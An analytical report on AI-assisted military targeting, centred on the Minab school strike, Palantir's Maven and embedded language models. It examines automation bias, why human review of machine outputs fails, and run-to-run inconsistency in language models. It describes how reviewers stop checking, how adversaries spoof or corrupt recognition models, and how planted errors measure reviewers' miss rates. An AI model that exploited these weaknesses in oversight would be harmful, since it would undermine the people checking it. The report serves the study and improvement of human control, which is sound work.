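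The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. That figure refers to preparing lists, not to the time a reviewer spent on the school. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The senators don't accept time pressure as an excuse, pointing out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

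Analysts could not update every record in time, so they reportedly began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until last. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays this detail from CNN. This order makes sense if the concern is that targets such as missile launchers will have moved, but it would not help anyone notice that a building's use had changed.

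The last missed opportunity was a review by the teams that assess risks to civilians. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials cited by Bloomberg attribute the lack of a review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. They do not claim that a review would have saved the school. Mapping the target's civilian surroundings might have revealed a playground, but a reviewer who trusted the same database entry could also have approved the target.

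### What people expected of Maven

Each of these failures can be explained without AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The officials said new technology was an unlikely cause and thought ordinary human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since software could have searched far more information than the analysts did. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

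Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

This contradicts the claim of human error less than it first seems to. A person who skips a check because she believes the software will do it has made a human error, and researchers call this kind of automation bias an error of omission. Software can contribute to such a mistake without producing a wrong output. People could make it without having a high opinion of Maven, as long as they assumed that a file was correct when the system gave no warning.

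Palantir, the company that makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's account of what it had promised and the officials' account of what personnel believed could therefore both be right.

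After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said they have already caught some anomalies. If so, the expectation was technically reasonable, but personnel had credited Maven with a capability that it didn't yet have, or had only in a weaker form.

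How much Maven did to put the school on the list is also disputed. Bloomberg reported that staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one. The New York Times had reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Either way, the wrong label was in the government's database before Maven processed it. The software may have raised the building's priority, but nobody has published the ranking.

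CNN's reporting complicated the story further in July, when its sources said that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats this and adds that the sources believed the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets.

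If that is right, some system flagged the stale data and the people in charge overrode the warning, which is close to the opposite of over-reliance. That account is also hard to reconcile with another point that The New Indian Express attributes to Bloomberg, that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the review.

The accounts could be reconciled if commanders waived the warnings in the target-development platform, and officers further along, working in Maven, then saw a file with no warning and took that as reassurance. Alternatively, the warnings may have been too common to be informative. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the systems flagged some of the Iranian target records as outdated. CNN's sources also said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was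 more than ten years old. An alert that appears on many files shows that the data is old, but not which building now has children in it. Both explanations are guesses, since no public document shows which alert, if any, was attached to the school's record or whether Maven displayed it.

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon could settle several of these points by publishing its report. Admiral Cooper of Central Command, who ordered the investigation, said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April.

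Central Command kept it, and Cohen's sources said the command also restricted access to the interviews with service members, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have reviewed all the intelligence relevant to such a strike, but as of early July nobody had asked it to. A US official told CNN that the formal inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another CNN source said both could have gone ahead at once.

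In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. Officials had still not stated the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

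The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published findings. It concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step, as the law requires, to check whether the school was a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

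Everything reported about what happened inside Central Command therefore comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen others who described procedures or gave background. CNN had three sources for its story about the ignored warnings. Some of CNN's sources may also have spoken to Bloomberg, so agreement between the two outlets is weaker confirmation than it looks. The many articles that repeat either story add no confirmation.

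Anonymous sources can have good reasons to withhold their names, but they may also have interests that shape what they say. An officer who approved targets may prefer to blame misleading software, someone close to Palantir would rather blame bad government data, and an opponent of Hegseth's staffing cuts has reason to emphasize the cuts. The six Israeli officers' accounts also call for caution, because these officers chose to speak to a journalist, and colleagues who spent ten minutes on each name may have seen no reason to contact him.

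Even honest sources could not show that the strike would not have happened without Maven, or without people's trust in it. They can only offer an opinion. They also describe only the target that went wrong. Nobody has published how many doubtful sites Central Command's reviewers caught and removed in the same week, and without that number readers cannot tell whether the checks were failing generally or failed badly once. The useful evidence would be every version of the target file, the log of which alerts appeared on whose screen, and the times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file.

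### How long a check takes

The 20-second figure comes from Gaza and the 1,000-target figure from Iran. Combining them illustrates how much the length of a check matters, but does not describe either war.

| Time spent on each target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in one ten-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 |

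At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve the whole list in less than one shift. At half an hour per target, a team of 20, reportedly the number of people the XVIII Airborne Corps needed to run its targeting on Maven, would have to work 25 hours each, or two and a half ten-hour shifts. That would be hard on the eve of a war, but possible. If planning lasted for weeks, as the senators say, there was time to check every first-day target for half an hour. If the staff had only two days, they would have needed more people or a shorter list.

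Armed forces prepare many targets long before a war begins, so a high number of strikes per hour does not prove that nobody examined the targets. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Central Command likely maintains a long-standing target list, according to The Truth International. A target approved in a minute on the day of a strike may have years of analysis behind it.

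At Minab, that earlier work was part of the problem. Years before, someone had correctly identified a military compound, and the resulting file made the building look like a well-established target. Preparation can justify a short final check only if the check tests whether the file is still accurate. That takes much less work than building the file, and in this case a recent satellite image might have been enough.

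Age alerts could reduce the work further. If a system flagged 200 of 1,000 records as too old (again, the numbers are invented), spending half an hour on each would take 100 person-hours, so ten people could finish in one shift. Commanders who dismiss the alerts without checking the records lose a way to decide where to use their limited time. The alerts save less time if most of the records are old, and commanders would then need to delay some of the strikes or find more reviewers to check the records properly.

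### Cautious people in a hurried organisation

These accounts seem to conflict with the experiments. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine, whereas the officer Abraham quoted said he processed dozens of machine-marked names a day. Both can be true, because the survey measured what people prefer when nobody is giving them orders. An officer on a targeting shift works under a rule about what to check, and his superiors notice when there are too few targets. Abraham's sources recalled constant pressure to produce more. Someone in that position can distrust Lavender and still approve its suggestions, because refusing them means arguing with his superiors.

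An organisation can rely on a tool more heavily than any of its members would choose to if its procedures contain no step that would catch the tool's mistakes. According to Abraham, the Israeli army created this situation when it stopped requiring officers to look at why Lavender had marked someone. Officers also told him that the number of people Lavender marked depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. An individual officer's trust in the software did not affect that threshold.

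In the Minab case, the reviewers may not have known that they were relying on a machine. Any aversion in the experiments was a response to a label saying that the advice came from AI. A lawyer at Central Command presumably saw a target file with a government classification, the sort of document that such lawyers accept every day. If she was wary of algorithms, nothing in the file would have prompted her to act on that wariness.

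Adding reviewers helps less than expected when they all depend on the same record. Suppose four people check a file and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing that it is wrong. If they consult different evidence, the chance that all four miss the error is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. If all four read only the same database entry, whatever misleads the first will probably mislead the others, and the chance that all four miss the error stays close to 70 percent. The Minab target went through a multi-stage review that traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, which looks like a lot of human control from the outside.

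This weakness is older than AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The New York Times compares the bombing with Minab and notes that George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

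The claim that AI caused the Minab strike is weak, and the claim that AI was irrelevant is not much stronger. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven had two effects that no software had at Belgrade. It let a small staff get through a very long list in a very short time, and it gave people another reason to think the checking might already have been done. Commanders and politicians chose to speed up planning, but the belief that Maven would flag stale data was held by individuals, and it is the best evidence in either case of automation bias in the strict sense. The experiments offer no reassurance about this belief because they did not test errors of omission.

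Palantir's fix to Maven may strengthen that habit. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so an officer at Central Command can more reasonably expect it to catch an outdated record than she could in February. That gives her less reason to check the satellite image herself.

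## What makes a person's check on a machine work?

Psychologists described the problem with Palantir's fix long before anyone built Maven. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can monitor and take over well only if they still do the work by hand. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits, but most of her points apply to an officer who approves targets.

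### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, in which people watch a display for rare signals, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't pay close attention to equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

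Skills also fade without practice. Someone who once ran a plant by hand but has since only monitored it may be a novice again, overshooting and correcting where he used to adjust the process in a few smooth moves. He will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when he needs the most skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The same could happen in targeting. An analyst who spent ten years finding launchers in drone footage can judge a program's labels, but a successor who has only approved labels has had little practice finding launchers herself.

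People who take over from a machine also need to know what has been going on. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A commander with ninety seconds to decide has no time for this and must rely on what is on the screen.

When a computer is given a job because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, nobody can follow its steps as it works. A supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That check might catch an error that puts a launcher in the middle of a lake, but it would not catch one in a database that lists a school as part of a naval base.

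The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 combined several of these problems. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, ice on the plane caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, which rarely happens because the automation normally prevents it. The computer warned them of the stall, but it also issued so many other alerts that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening.

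Later reviews describe when people check badly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose something and the advice was hard to verify. The evidence is patchy, because few of those studies reported whether the difference from a control condition was statistically significant. An officer who has forty candidate targets on her list and cannot see under the netting faces both competing tasks and advice that is hard to verify.

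The experiments on soldiers used advice that was wrong about half the time. A study of 27 radiologists came closer to testing a machine that people have learned to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Only the first ten suggestions were used to build trust, and all of them were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

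### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Both have an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless a person stops it, and a mode in which the computer picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot, discusses its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army and Navy used these very similar systems.

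The Army trusted the Patriot missile system to engage targets automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made this the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt the system.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. If those were all the engagements, two of the eleven were against friendly aircraft, or 18 percent, the same rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

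In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. A human was in the loop but had little to check the identification against. According to MIT Technology Review, operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for an enemy missile shows an operator how the computer classified the track, but not how good the evidence was.

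The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated. According to SpaceNews, its summary said that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A larger role for operators would have helped much less while these faults remained. The board wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

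Patriot officers' skills had faded too, though not only because a computer did the work. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied. The Army then deployed them where many allied aircraft were flying.

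*Machine Failing* (2024) disagrees about the cause. It traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes the broader claim that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The broader claim seems right about the data an operator can see, since training cannot add data to a screen, but too strong about everything else, because the Army could have changed Patriot's default mode and drills at any time after the system entered service.

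The Navy trusted its sailors more. On an Aegis ship, several qualified people work on identifying each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that queries an aircraft's identity may be faulty, and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, which would provide independent evidence. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, the manual says the crew must assume the contact is an enemy.

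The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot crews often faced faster threats and more crowded skies, and the worst accident happened on an Aegis ship.

### Vincennes and Petrov

In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

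According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew would have done better to believe the machine, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense.

It is less clear that the *Vincennes* crew distrusted the machine. In their study of the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew "rejected" the correct output, and use the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They cite the 2024 report for this, but that report says the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and people cannot reject advice they have not taken in. Better reasons to trust the computer would help a crew that thinks it is wrong, but a crew that misreads it needs a clearer display or less to do at once. *Machine Failing* gives more support to the second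 remedy, because it counts *Vincennes* among the accidents in which software development choices were central. The system could have held the right data and still misled people under fire if its display made a climb hard to see.

Five years earlier, a Soviet officer had been right to doubt a machine. Scharre's *Army of None* opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. By his later account, Oko had reported only five missiles, too few for an American first strike, and ground radar did not confirm them.

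Petrov could compare the warning with data from a second sensor, ground radar, and with his idea of what a real attack would look like. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. His idea of an attack could also have been wrong. People remember Petrov because he was right, but we cannot infer from his case how often officers who reason this way would be right.

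Teaching people to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crews, but it might have done nothing for the crew of the *Vincennes*, or made things worse. The crews in both cases lacked a good way to tell a correct output from a wrong one.

### A thousand targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong (all the numbers here are invented). A reviewer with independent evidence, such as a new satellite image of each site, catches 80 of the errors and misses 20. A reviewer who sees only the system's own data catches 10 and misses 90, because she can find only the errors visible in that data, such as coordinates that don't match the description.

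If neither reviewer rejects any sound targets, about 2 percent of the targets the first reviewer approves are wrong, compared with about 9 percent for the second and 10 percent with no review. With either reviewer, the army can truthfully say that a person approved every target.

Reviewers also reject sound targets. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 sound ones, that is 45 mistaken rejections each. The reviewer with the images then makes 125 rejections, of which 80 are right, while the other makes 55, of which only 10 are right. A commander who looks into the other reviewer's rejections will find that about four in five are wrong, and may start to overrule her.

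Suppose the maker then improves the software and halves its errors to 50. The reviewer with the images notices that she rarely finds an error, stops opening the images, and catches only 10 percent of the errors.

| | Wrong targets proposed | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer sees only the system's data | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Reviewer has independent evidence | 100 | 80% | 20 |
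| Better software, but the reviewer stops looking | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The new software makes half as many errors, but more than twice as many wrong targets get through. If the reviewer misses 90% of errors, the software must make fewer than about 22 per 1,000 for the army to be better off than it was with the old software and a proper check, which let through roughly 20 (22 × 0.9 ≈ 20). An army therefore cannot tell whether an upgrade has made it safer unless it measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

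### Measures that might help

**Independent sources** make the most difference in this example, but none of the experiments on soldiers compared reviewers who had a separate source with reviewers who did not. The closest are the Israeli experiments, which showed people some of the evidence behind a recommendation. Sources that agree may also not be independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gunners all pointed to the enemy. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were presumably looking at the same figures, and the intercepts showed that enemies were nearby but not that those figures were the enemy.

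Checking takes a lot of time. At half an hour per target, the whole list takes 500 person-hours. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decision themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

**A second reviewer** doubles the person-hours, but not the waiting time if both work at once. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which weakens the case for this measure. The *Vincennes* had several trained people identifying tracks, all under the stress of the same battle. A second reviewer with her own source of information would probably help most if she didn't know what the first had decided.

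**AI-specific training** has conflicting evidence, and nearly all of it comes from outside the military. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, lists training and stressing users' accountability among the things that reduce the bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, says that the interventions tested by then, including those aimed at getting people to verify the advice, had had little success. The West Point study did not test training.

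Some of the disagreement may be about whether training means telling people that software makes mistakes or giving them practice at finding those mistakes. Bainbridge favoured practice, and suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. An analyst could do the same by identifying a few targets each day without any labels. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. All this takes working hours but does not add to the time needed for a strike. She thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, which would conflict with an army's aims if it bought the system to save on people.

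**Displayed confidence** is quick to read. Goddard and colleagues list updated confidence levels among the features that reduce bias, along with where the advice appears on the screen and whether the software offers information or a recommendation. But a confidence score helps only if it is accurate in the conditions of use. If the depot's vehicles have a score of 0.82, about 82 percent of detections with that score should be real launchers, even under netting or in rain. If only 60 percent are, the score makes the reviewer's judgement worse.

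Explaining a model's output to the person checking it has mixed results. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made users think for longer when they disagreed with the model. That extra thinking helps a reviewer but slows the review. The paper also cites research in which explanations made people more confident and less likely to notice a serious error.

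Designers can also choose which step to leave to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing a simulated attack between a pilot and a computer. Participants responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to release the weapon than when everything was automatic. This suggests that having something to do keeps people alert, but it does not show that they would have noticed a wrong target.

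**Planted errors** are false targets that supervisors mix in with the real ones. They might keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The Australian cadets who noticed one wrong label and then ignored the rest behaved much as she predicted. Exposing people to failures has also had little success in health care.

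Planted errors are a more promising way to measure how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose supervisors add 50 to the list of 1,000 targets, and the reviewer catches 5 of them along with 10 real errors. She seems to catch about a tenth of the errors, so the list probably held around 100 real ones, of which she missed about 90. The estimate is rough with so few planted errors, and it assumes that they are as hard to spot as real ones. The planted errors also add 5 percent to the reviewing time, and the army would need a very dependable way to remove every one she approves as a target before anyone attacks it.

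**Minimum review times** are an obvious response to reports of 20-second target approvals in Gaza, but none of the experiments on soldiers tested one. Raising the review time from 20 seconds to five minutes multiplies the work by fifteen, and a reviewer with no new information may spend the extra time waiting. A minimum would make more sense as a limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift, because headquarters would then be under pressure to provide more staff or shorten the target list.

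**Logs of overrides** take a few seconds per target, or a few minutes if reviewers have to write down their reasons. Bainbridge doubted that record-keeping holds people's attention, since they "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Logs are also hard to interpret. In the example above, one reviewer rejects 12.5 percent of targets and the other 5.5 percent, but a low figure could mean either that the software is good or that the reviewer isn't checking. An army can tell which only if it later finds out which targets were wrong, or if it has planted some errors. I expect logs to be more useful to investigators after an accident than to the reviewers.

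**Software that re-checks intelligence**, such as the functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab, is the fastest of these measures. Nobody has published how many errors those functions catch or miss. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced errors, but participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and followed some alerts that were wrong. A re-checking program could bring the same benefits, but it could also bring the same two problems, particularly if it reads the same outdated database as the program it checks.

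More alerts do not always make people pay attention. American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance software apparently played a part. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars for an update with more prominent warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later.

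An alert that the reviewer cannot dismiss might work better. For example, the software could hold any file with an old image until someone has opened a new image. But this would work only if commanders left the hold switched on, and they reportedly bypassed the age warnings before the strikes on Iran.

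## Can a commander predict what a system will do?

A reviewer who has one shift to check 1,000 targets needs to know where the software tends to go wrong, so that she can spend her time there. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon needs to know this even more, because nobody will check the targets the weapon picks.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the common demand that AI should do what we expect, for reasons we can understand. "What we expect" can mean two things, so the demand raises three questions.

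Suppose a drone searches a district for rocket launchers and dives on the first one it finds. Its maker may have good evidence that it is *consistent*, picking a real launcher 95 times in 100 under given conditions. The officer who launches it still can't *anticipate* which launcher it will strike, or when. And if it dives on a grain truck, even an engineer may never *understand* what about the truck set it off.

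An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A landmine is consistent, and anyone can understand how it works, but nobody can predict who will step on it or when.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* that users may fail to predict a system's correct outcomes as well as its errors. If the drone hits a real launcher behind the bakery at opening time, the strike is correct by the drone's own standard and doesn't count towards its error rate, but the officer might never have launched the drone had he known where and when it would strike.

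### Where surprises come from

The simplest source of surprise is a scene unlike those in the training data. A model trained to recognise launchers from summer photographs may do badly in snow and may give no sign that anything is wrong.

An enemy can create unfamiliar scenes on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* lists corrupted data and spoofing by an adversary's AI among the obstacles to using AI for strategic warning. Deception is harder to allow for than weather because an enemy can target the software's weaknesses. An enemy who discovers that a certain camouflage net defeats the recognition model will use it wherever possible, and an error rate measured before the discovery will then be a poor guide to the model's performance.

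Opposing systems can also surprise both sides by reacting to each other. Neither army can test its software against the other's real software before a war. UNIDIR (2023) warns that a malfunction can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an army's own components can also conflict when combined, even if each produces a valid output. Within one headquarters, for example, one program might send a surveillance drone home to save fuel while another plans a strike that depends on the drone's video.

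Updates can also make a system harder to predict. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023, which *PromptResponse* (2026) gives as an example of how commercial models change over time. If half the numbers were prime, guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

Some systems change even when nobody updates their code. Richard and colleagues describe AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and keep a memory of earlier work. Because that memory grows, an agent that an army tested in spring is no longer quite the same by summer.

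### The same question, a different answer

Language models add a source of unpredictability that older targeting software didn't have. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, and so give the same answer to the same prompt.

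In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that point may change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined these shifts on several kinds of graphics processor and with different batch sizes.

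The best-known military test is *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to advise the US president in its own words. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated the process 20 times.

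Their score runs from about 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. On average, replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or higher as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models scored above 0.25 at the default temperature, and the OpenAI models still did at a temperature of 0.2.

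One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against militia boats. A president would want to know that the same software could have recommended either. But both answers also called for talks with the other side and United Nations involvement, so the paper's claim that such answers share "few to no similarities" seems too strong. The study also doesn't compare the software with people, and twenty staff officers would probably write different memos too.

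Prompts that meant the same thing but used different words also produced answers that differed in meaning, even with the temperature at zero. According to the paper's abstract, this effect can exceed that of random sampling. The results support that claim less clearly, because rewording that kept the meaning caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2, and much less than the default temperature. The larger effects came from prompts that also changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role, and a good adviser might answer those differently too.

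The problem persists in newer models, although the recent measurements come from civilian tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research questions and airline customer service. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

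Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The scores remained low for every model. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

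Other recent work helps to show where the variation occurs:

| Study | Repeated task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Deciding twice whether answers met a marking criterion | A language model agreed with itself on 71 of 82 |
| *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* | Answering 44 questions about one paper, eight times | Similarity of 0.92 for factual questions, 0.66 on average |
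| *ARIA* | Six jobs on a car's touchscreen system, five times each | Same result for jobs of one to three steps, unstable above seven |

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) found the most variation on open-ended questions, and the questions involved in advising a president are also open-ended. In *ARIA* (2026), the model gave the same verdict whenever it reached one, but it sometimes failed to finish long jobs. Longer jobs give small differences more chances to matter. If each step goes the same way 98 percent of the time, a ten-step job takes the same path about 82 percent of the time, and a fifty-step job about 36 percent.

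*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also tested a model that gives a probability with each verdict. Over five passes, its verdict changed on only about 3 percent of one set of cases, and all of those were close calls, with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Variation of this kind is useful to a commander because a changed verdict shows that the case needs a closer look.

Five identical answers are weak evidence that a model is right, since a model that reads an outdated database entry may label a school as a naval building every time. Good calibration doesn't solve this either. A model that reports 80 percent confidence in every answer and is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate better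 than before, but on the research questions, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

### What a clean test can prove

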